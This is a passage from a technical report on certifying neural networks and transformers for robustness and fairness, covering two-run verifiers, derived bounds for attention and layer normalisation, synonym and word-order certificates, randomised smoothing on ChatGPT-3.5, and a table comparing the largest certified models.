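for n classes, plus a small term for the approximation of the sigmoid function. This is zero for two classes, 0.33 for five, and 0.99 for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. VeryDiff and TwoSafe instead require a margin of t over every competitor, which every confident output satisfies. Less confident outputs can satisfy it too. With 50,256 equally strong competitors, a margin of ln 9 over each corresponds to a confidence of only 0.02%, although the same margin means 90% with two answers. The proof remains sound, but it has to cover many outputs that the confidence condition was meant to exclude. For a language model, it would be more natural to state the threshold as a margin from the start.

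TwoSafe also solves up to one linear program for every ordered pair of different classes. This means up to two programs when the classes are Yes and No, and up to about 2.5 billion when every token in the vocabulary is a class.

### From 15 units to 500

The 2026 paper puts the previous limit for verifying this kind of global robustness at 15 ReLU units, although the 2024 paper describes its networks as having up to 50 neurons. TwoSafe verified a network with 500 ReLU units and another with six layers of 50. The next table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which it succeeded, with a limit of two hours per task. The lowest threshold tested was 60%.

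| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | Largest change per input | One run confident | Both runs confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% (1.5 s) | 60% (2.0 s) |
| Particle physics (LHC) | 16 | 2 × 40 | 0.001 | 90% (0.7 s) | 80% (58 s) |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS) | 5 | 6 × 50 | 0.001 | 70% (6,742 s) | 60% (6,914 s) |
| Activity recognition (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% (1.4 s) | 60% (11 s) |
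| Activity recognition (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99% (2.5 s) | 90% (11 s) |

The 2024 tool proved the law school properties too. On the LHC network it either ran out of time or reported false counterexamples, and on HAR it ran out of memory.

Depth seems to be a bigger obstacle than the number of inputs. HAR has by far the most inputs, but none of TwoSafe's proofs on it needed splitting. The HAR network was trained with a penalty on the size of its weights, which probably helped. The six-layer network needed up to 168,798 splits, even though its tasks covered only part of the input space.

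A proof of this kind can hold trivially because the network never reaches the required confidence. Athavale and colleagues looked for inputs that reach it and found them for every network except ACAS, so the ACAS results may not apply to any real decision. TwoSafe found a real violation on HAR at the larger change, with both runs more than 60% confident.

### Using the shared input in every layer

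RACoon, Banerjee and Singh's verifier, also uses the connection between runs. It takes several images that all receive the same unknown perturbation and computes how many of them the network is certain to classify correctly.

If two images receive the same perturbation e, between −1 and 1, linear bound propagation might show that the first margin is at least 0.5 + e and the second at least 0.5 − e. Either bound can fall to −0.5, so separate analysis cannot certify either image. But the two bounds always average 0.5, so at least one margin is positive for every e, and no single perturbation can make the network misclassify both images.

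An earlier method already combined final linear bounds like this, but RACoon also changes how the verifier obtains them. α-CROWN picks the slopes of its lines to give the best bound for one run. RACoon adjusts the slopes in all layers of several runs together, along with the weights in the average, to make the combined bound as high as possible. It uses integer variables only for the outputs of the runs, so the number of these variables doesn't grow with the number of ReLUs.

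Banerjee and Singh tested convolutional ReLU networks on groups of 20 MNIST images and groups of 10 images from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The table covers four of their 14 settings, with the training method in brackets, and shows the average share of images certain to keep the correct label under the worst shared perturbation.

| Network | Separate runs | Linked at the input only | RACoon | RACoon time |
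|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small (ordinary) | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% | 5.2 s |
| MNIST, small (COLT) | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% | 2.7 s |
| CIFAR10, small (interval bounds) | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% | 6.8 s |
| CIFAR10, large (DiffAI) | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 11.9 s |

The second and third rows show the largest gains on each dataset. COLT, DiffAI and training with interval bounds are all training methods that make networks easier to certify.

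The same idea applies to the nurse and the plumber, with the question in place of the shared perturbation. To rule out a confident Yes for the nurse and a confident No for the plumber, the verifier must show that for every question at least one of

t − m(q, nurse) and t + m(q, plumber)

is zero or more. It is enough that their average is never negative, which means that the nurse's margin never exceeds the plumber's by more than 2t. So with equal weights, this method proves the same condition as a bound on the difference. It can also choose other weights, and it would repeat the calculation with the two users exchanged.

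### Difference rules for attention

Published verifiers that model two runs do not appear to cover attention. VeryDiff and TwoSafe handle fully connected ReLU networks, and RACoon's tests used convolutional ones. Related tools compare a network with a quantised copy, whose numbers have fewer digits. QEBVerif computes bounds on the difference at each layer, while *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) propagates the two networks separately. The related work on transformers that Liu and colleagues review concerns single runs, and Bollig notes that there has been little research on transformer verification so far.

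The rules that a differential verifier would need are not hard to derive. Let a prime mark the second run, and let Δ stand for the first run's value minus the second's. The difference between two products of a query and a key is

q · k − q′ · k′ = Δq · k + q′ · Δk.

This is exact, and the second term vanishes if the key is the same in both runs. Otherwise each term is a product of two uncertain vectors, but one of them is a difference, which may be small. For the earlier ranges, with q in [1, 2] and k in [−1, 1], the best planes had an error of 0.5 at the centre for each run, or 1 in total. If q and k each change by at most 0.01 between the runs, the errors for the two new products are 0.01 and 0.005.

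For the softmax, the verifier can use Ataei's bound, which limits the total change in the attention weights to half the spread of the score changes. Only the spread matters because raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the weights.

The head's output changes because the weights change and because the values do:

Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ − Σⱼ p′ⱼv′ⱼ = Σⱼ Δpⱼ vⱼ + Σⱼ p′ⱼ Δvⱼ.

For a single coordinate, the first sum is at most half the total absolute change in the weights times the range of the values, because the weight changes sum to zero. The second sum is at most the largest absolute change in any value.

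Suppose a head has 64 coordinates with the ranges above, its values lie between −1 and 1, and every query, key and value coordinate differs by at most 0.01 between the runs. Working with intervals gives:

| Quantity | Difference from separate bounds | Difference from these rules |
|---|---|---|
| One product | up to 4 | up to 0.03 |
| Attention score | up to 32 | up to 0.24 |
| One output coordinate | up to 2 | up to 0.25 |

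Layer normalisation has a similar rule. Before the learned scaling, the difference between the two runs' normalised vectors has length at most 2‖Δh‖/s, where ‖Δh‖ is the length of the difference between the input vectors and s is the standard deviation in either run, including the small constant. The verifier still needs a lower bound on s that holds for every question.

With these rules, the bounds on the difference still depend on the range of values in each run. The term Δq · k, for instance, multiplies a difference by a key that may vary over the whole set of questions. If that set is very large, k has a wide range, and even a modest Δq can produce a large bound. The verifier would then have to split the set into groups of similar questions and prove the property for each group.

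### Why a changed token limits the gain

Differential bounds work best when the two runs start close together. For an undecided ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1 in both runs, separate zonotopes leave a combined error of 0.5. The differential rule leaves an error of half the largest difference between the inputs:

| Largest difference | Error, separate zonotopes | Error, differential rule |
|---|---|---|
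| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The advantage disappears when the difference reaches half the width of the range. TwoSafe also keeps the separate bounds and combines them with the differential bound at the end, so a loose differential bound need not make the final result worse.

The advantage can disappear sooner in attention. If the queries, keys and values in the last example differ by up to 0.1, each score can change by up to 2.4, and the changes can differ from each other by up to 4.8. The softmax bound then allows the attention weights to change by 2.4 in total, but no two sets of weights can differ by more than 2 in total. The rules therefore add nothing to separate bounds. A zonotope might still give a tighter bound than this interval calculation, because some of the 64 terms in a score can cancel.

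Swapping "nurse" for "plumber" is a large change compared with those in TwoSafe's tests. On HAR, whose inputs range from −1 to 1, TwoSafe changed inputs by at most 0.01, and its proofs already failed more often at 0.01 than at 0.001. A token swap can change every coordinate of an embedding, by amounts that the model's embeddings fix. In BERT-tiny, even the nearest token lay far outside the certified balls.

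But the change starts at a single position, and the verifier knows it exactly. Multiplying the known difference by the key matrix adds no error, so if the model gives the two professions nearly equal keys, the verifier can use that. In the first layer, a position after the profession has the same query in both runs, and only one of its keys and one of its values change. If p is the weight on the profession, v the profession's value, and a the weighted average of the other values, the head's output is

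(1 − p)a + pv.

The average a is the same in both runs because the other scores do not change, so the outputs differ by p(v − a) − p′(v′ − a). If every value lies between −1 and 1 and the profession gets at most 5% of the attention in each run, the outputs differ by at most 0.2, however different the two professions' embeddings are.

From the second layer on, the queries, keys and values at all later positions can differ between the runs, and the differences depend on the question. The residual connection also carries the full original change forward at the profession's position, where later layers can use it again. Whether a differential verifier could keep the bounds small through all 12 layers of GPT-2 small would depend on how small the attention weights on the profession are, and on whether the verifier could prove they are that small for every question in the set.

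## The largest models and perturbation sets certified so far

Published certification results rarely combine a large model with a large perturbation set. The proofs that cover the most prompts are for small or shallow models. Results for models with more than 100 million parameters cover only tiny changes to embeddings, rely on samples or measurements, or apply to a modified version of the model.

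### Synonyms at every position

Bonaert and colleagues were the first to certify transformers on long texts in which every word may change to any of its synonyms. Their verifier, DeepT, uses a new shape, the multi-norm zonotope. In an ordinary zonotope, each unknown ranges from −1 to 1 independently of the others, which suits a box. The multi-norm version can also limit a group of unknowns jointly, for example by requiring their squares to sum to at most 1, which suits a ball in Euclidean distance. Suppose the margin depends on 128 unknowns, each with a coefficient of 0.01. They can lower the margin by up to 1.28 if they vary independently, but by only 0.01 × √128, or about 0.11, if their squares sum to at most 1.

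DeepT certified balls around embeddings with an average radius 28 times that of the best earlier method. Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT only with the 2020 method by Shi and colleagues, so their results do not show whether BuFFeT's bounds are tighter than DeepT's.

Bonaert and colleagues also report a high success rate for synonyms. They estimate that enumeration would take 100 to 1,000 times as long, which roughly indicates how many prompts the sets contain. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2022) write in *Faith* that verifying a transformer takes seconds and running one takes milliseconds. If a proof takes about as long as 1,000 runs, the enumeration involves 100,000 to a million prompts, or more if the GPU processes them in batches. By the earlier estimate, a million 20-token prompts would take less than two hours even on a 70-billion-parameter model. So DeepT saved a lot of time on these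 sets, but enumeration could probably have checked every prompt in them too.

Reproducing every experiment with the released code, eth-sri's *DeepT*, requires a GPU with 24 GB of memory, although 11 GB is enough for the faster version of the verifier. The code's worked example for embedding balls uses a six-layer transformer.

The perturbation sets in Xu and colleagues' experiments can be much larger. Their best model had the same certified accuracy for six changed words as for one because the final stage of its training used only interval bounds, which taught it to withstand changes at every position at once. Models trained for a particular limit on the number of changed words tend to lose certified accuracy when the test allows more changes.

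A 20-word sentence with eight alternatives per word gives 1.1 × 10¹⁰ prompts if up to six words change. The model that Xu and colleagues certified with interval bounds alone reached 76.6%. Its certificates hold for every combination of changes, which is 1.2 × 10¹⁹ prompts for such a sentence. Running them all would take about 30,000 years at the rate assumed earlier, even for a model with only a million parameters, so enumeration cannot prove what the bounds prove here. However, Xu and colleagues had to train the model for this purpose and remove the division from layer normalisation.

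All these certificates require the number of tokens to stay the same. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) removes this restriction for one-layer transformers and certifies them against insertions, deletions, substitutions, swaps and combinations of these. An earlier method, ARC, could handle such edits only in recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a state forward. The equivalence in the title extends this approach to one-layer transformers.

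### Every order of a passage

In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) prove that one trained model predicts the same next token for every ordering of the words in a passage. Each prompt consists of a fixed text, then the passage, then a question mark. Stambler and colleagues call the model overwhelmed if the fixed text makes its output independent of what follows.

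One passage is a version of the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token and ignoring capitals, it has 26 tokens, with "to" and "the" three times each and "be" and "is" twice each. The number of different orders is

26! / (3! × 3! × 2! × 2!) ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴.

The other passage, from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, has 27 tokens, with "the" appearing four times and "his" twice, so it has 27!/48, or about 2.3 × 10²⁶, distinct orders. If the tokeniser splits any of the rarer words, both numbers are higher.

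The test compares two quantities. The worst-case deviation W is the largest amount by which any single logit can differ between two prompts in the set. The margin M is the gap between the two highest logits on one sampled prompt. The next token is the same for the whole set if

W < M/2.

The top logit can fall by at most W and any other can rise by at most W, so the margin M between them shrinks by at most 2W. If M is 2.5, for example, W has to be below 1.25 to guarantee the same answer. One run of the model gives M, and almost all the work goes into finding an upper limit for W.

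The design of the model makes this easier than usual. It has a single layer of width 512, which adds the outputs of attention and the feed-forward part, and both take the same normalised vectors as input. The last token is always a question mark, so the feed-forward part has the same input at that position in every run and contributes nothing to W. Attention can contribute only because the model encodes positions by rotating queries and keys, which makes a word's attention score, but not its value vector, depend on its position. Rearranging the passage therefore changes only how much attention each word receives.

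Let f be the largest share of attention that the whole passage can receive, and let g be the difference between its largest and smallest possible shares. For one head, each coordinate of the output then changes by at most

2gF + 2fG,

where F and G are limits on the size of the vectors from the fixed text and from the passage. Multiplying by a sensitivity constant for the output matrix gives W. To find f and g, Stambler and colleagues use a linear program that assigns tokens to positions. For 26 tokens it has 26 × 26 = 676 variables. The best solution to an assignment problem of this kind always includes a real order of the tokens, so this step adds no error.

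The formula also explains why the fixed text has to be long. If every token had the same attention score, a 26-token passage would receive 34% of the attention after 50 fixed tokens, but only 5% after 500. Stambler and colleagues tried fixed texts of up to 500 tokens, made of random characters, sentences from news articles, or the words "what is it" repeated. Their bound on W barely changed until the fixed text reached about 180 tokens, then dropped sharply at that length and again at around 350. With some of the longer texts, they were able to complete a proof.

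They also let the model generate more tokens, adding each one to the fixed text. The bound stayed roughly constant for the Hamlet passage after repeated or random text. For the Hemingway passage and the news sentences, it rose after a few tokens and the proofs stopped. Even with one layer, then, a proof for the first token does not always extend to the rest of the answer.

This kind of invariance is often a fault. In one of the paper's examples, a program sets a = 1 and then b = a + 1. Swapping the two lines breaks the program, and a model that provably gives the same output for both orders cannot detect the error.

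Stambler and colleagues also give an algorithm for passages made of arbitrary tokens, but their experiments cover only rearrangements. Arbitrary passages are harder because the normalisation Stambler and colleagues define averages each coordinate over all positions, so new words shift the vector even at the question mark. Rearranging the same words leaves every average unchanged. They say the available bounds for models with more layers are "too loose to be useful in practice".

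### Every input of a tiny model

The proofs by Gross and colleagues cover every possible input, which is a list of four numbers. The models are correspondingly small, each with one layer, one attention head, no feed-forward part and 8,320 parameters. The shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy than enumeration does, for a reason that is relevant to larger models.

A trained model finds the largest number by attending more strongly to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The 2²⁵ proof uses this structure to check only lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), and derives the results for the remaining lists from these. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the three numbers, compared with 16.8 million possible inputs.

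Even shorter proofs save work by not examining every entry of the model's matrices. The matrix that gives the attention scores consists mostly of one simple pattern. The strength of that pattern, measured by its singular value, is about 7,800, and the next strongest has a value of 13. What remains after removing the main pattern looks like noise. If a proof does not examine the noise entry by entry, it has to assume the most harmful arrangement that the noise's overall size allows. This table shows how much that assumption can lower the guaranteed accuracy:

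| Part simplified | Guarantee with more detailed limits on the noise | Guarantee with singular values alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 67.5% | 28.4% |
| Direct path | 63.3% | 0.0003% |

The direct path is the last number's contribution to the logits that bypasses attention. It barely affects the real predictions, since its entries have a typical size of 2.5, while the copying path favours the right number by about 22 on average. But using the crudest bound on the direct path's noise reduces the guarantee to the equivalent of 57 inputs out of 16.8 million.

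Gross and colleagues describe the problem as compounding structureless errors. When nobody knows how the noise in one component combines with the noise in another, a proof has to allow for the worst combination, which can grow quickly even if the noise is small in practice. They observed this in single-layer models, and deeper models have many more components whose errors can combine.

### Certificates from a vote

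Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on the layers, so model size matters only because larger models take more compute per run. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply it to ChatGPT-3.5, which they can query but not inspect.

In its basic form, smoothing keeps s randomly chosen words of an n-word prompt and hides the rest. The model answers many of these altered prompts, and smoothing returns the most common answer.

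Suppose a second prompt differs from the first in d words. Whenever the random choice hides all d of them, both prompts leave the same text, so the model gives the same answer. The probability that at least one changed word stays visible is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

and no answer's share of the vote can differ between the two prompts by more than Δ. With two possible answers, the smoothed answer is certain to stay the same if the winner's share minus Δ is above one half.

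For a 20-word prompt with four visible words, and an answer that wins 95% of the vote, the numbers are:

| Changed words | Δ | Lowest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The certificate covers any change to any two words, or about 4.8 × 10¹¹ prompts with a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's. The guarantee is statistical because the 95% is estimated from samples, so the calculation has to use the lower end of a confidence interval.

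Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each input and used a 95% confidence level, so up to one certificate in 20 may be wrong even if every assumption holds. They certified an average of 1.58 changed words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for math word problems. An earlier method that leaves the hidden positions blank averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 respectively.

Several changes to the basic method weaken the certificate. One multiplies Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, meant to reflect how often the answer stays the same even when a changed word remains visible. In the example, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 raises the number of certified words from two to eight. A value below 1 would have to hold for every permitted replacement, which the samples cannot establish because they all start from the original prompt.

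They also fill the hidden positions with synonyms so the text still makes sense. The proof requires two prompts to become identical once the changed words are hidden, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so if "nurse" becomes "carer" and "plumber" becomes "pipefitter", the two filled-in texts still differ. The proof works only if the method chooses the new words based on the visible words alone.

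Because of two further steps, the radii are better read as estimates of robustness than as guarantees. Before the vote, a language model removes the less important words, so the certified number of changes applies to the shortened text, not to the original prompt. The method then groups the samples by meaning and counts votes only within the largest group. The limit Δ applies to shares among all samples, and a share within one group can change by more than Δ.

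Even a sound smoothing certificate would apply only to the voting version of ChatGPT-3.5, which needs many runs for every answer, and not to the original model. For a short list of alternatives, testing each one directly is better. The 1,000 runs that Wang and colleagues use on one prompt would be enough to test 1,000 professions in the nurse's prompt, and would show exactly whether the original model's answer changes. Smoothing has an advantage when the list is far too long to run and people are willing to use the slower model.

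### Measured agreement in a billion-parameter model

The largest open model for which a paper reports certificates is several times the size of GPT-2, but these certificates are of a different kind. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) covers all 22 layers of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and three layers of a Llama model with 3 billion. For each layer, the method builds a copy in a simple explicit format and records how closely the copy's output matches the original's on a few prompts. The certificate also contains digital fingerprints of the files, so that anyone can repeat the measurement and check that the files have not changed.

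The copies use the same weights as the originals, so the only differences come from how the two programs carry out the calculation. For TinyLlama, Andric measured these differences on four short prompts totaling 90 tokens and ten harder ones totaling 251. A block passes if, among other conditions, the error is at most 0.01 on at least 94% of the tokens. On the test text, the complete copy's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, was within 0.00006 of the original's.

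Andric also proved a theorem, which the proof assistant Lean has checked, about how errors in the blocks add up. If the copy of block i is never off by more than εᵢ, and the Lipschitz constant of block j is at most Lⱼ, then the outputs of the two complete models differ by at most

Σᵢ εᵢ × (Lᵢ₊₁ × Lᵢ₊₂ × … × L_last).

The theorem is sound, but applying it to every prompt would require values of εᵢ and Lⱼ that hold for all inputs. Andric measured errors for εᵢ and assumes that the constants Lⱼ exist. The estimates of Lⱼ for five blocks range from 160,000 to 600,000. If Lⱼ is at least 160,000 for the other 17, the 0.002 error in the first block could grow to more than 10¹⁰⁶ by the last. The largest error Andric observed anywhere in the complete copy was 2.13.

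Andric says that the certificates give no formal guarantee for all inputs. They also do not compare two prompts. Even a proof that the copy equals the original would not show that the copy gives a nurse and a plumber the same answer. The method's practical use is in auditing, because it records the exact weights tested and the results.

### The records compared

The table separates proofs from results that rest on samples or measurements. Where a paper does not state a parameter count, the count is calculated from the model's dimensions. The count for Stambler and colleagues' model assumes separate input and output embedding matrices, which would together hold more than 90% of the parameters.

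| Source | Model | Perturbation set and prompts covered | Guarantee | Result | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 1 layer, 8,320 parameters | Every list of four numbers: 16.8 million | Exact proof | 99.92% accuracy | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for the whole set |
| Liao and colleagues | Sparsemax, 1 layer, about 1,600 neurons | Ball of radius 0.01 around driving data | Exact proof | 69% certified | 223 s in a separate test |
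| Stambler and colleagues | 1 layer, about 34 million | Every order of a passage: 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Proof by bounds | Succeeds after some long fixed texts | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Small retrained classifier | Up to 6 synonyms: 1.1 × 10¹⁰ for 20 words | Proof by bounds | 77.4% certified accuracy | – |
| Bonaert and colleagues | Sentiment classifiers | Synonyms at every word: perhaps 10⁵ to 10⁶ | Proof by bounds | High certified rate | 100 to 1,000 times less than enumeration |
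| Liu and colleagues | 6 layers, about 9 million plus embeddings | Ball around one word's embedding | Proof by bounds | Radius up to 3.6 times the baseline's | 974 s |
| Kaulen and colleagues | Vision transformers, 2 to 3 layers, about 70,000 | Every colour value may change by 1/255 | Proof by bounds and splitting | 125 of 200 tasks | At most 100 s |
| Athavale and colleagues | 500 ReLU units, no attention | Any two inputs within 0.001 of each other | Two-run proof by bounds | Holds above 60% confidence | 1.4 s |
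| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-tiny, 2 layers, 4.4 million | Ball of radius 0.002: one prompt | Sampled estimate | 95% passed | 0.7 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 12 layers, 124 million | Ball of radius 0.002 | Sampled estimate | 40% passed | About 18 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, 355 million, attention in the second layer only | Ball of radius 0.0005 | Sampled estimate | 41.1% passed | About 2,700 s |
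| Andric | TinyLlama, 22 layers, 1.1 billion | Ten prompts, each compared with a copy of the model | Measurement | At least 94% of tokens match closely | 16 s for all ten |
| Wang and colleagues | Smoothed ChatGPT-3.5 | Any change to 1.58 words on average, after shortening | Statistical, with further assumptions | Average over 2,000 film reviews | 1,000 runs |

Among these transformers, only the tiny models of Gross and colleagues have proofs that cover pairs in which neither input is fixed in advance. The other proofs compare variants of one known input.

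GPT-2 small is the largest unmodified language model in the table with a result about its answer over a continuous region. Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier result of that kind at this size. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small and 29,000 times as many as the model of Stambler and colleagues.

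Verification time can grow much faster than the model. GPT-2 medium has 2.9 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but Zhang and colleagues needed 12 to 120 times as long to verify its second layer, depending on which of their two timings for the smaller model is right.

Enumeration time grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. At the speed assumed earlier, a trillion-parameter model needs about 80 seconds to check the nurse's prompt with 1,000 professions, and 13 hours to check the 596,001 prompts with up to three changes among 20 words. A mixture-of-experts model would take less time because each token uses only some of the weights. A trillion weights take up two terabytes in a 16-bit format, so the runs need a cluster of GPUs, which would also finish them sooner.
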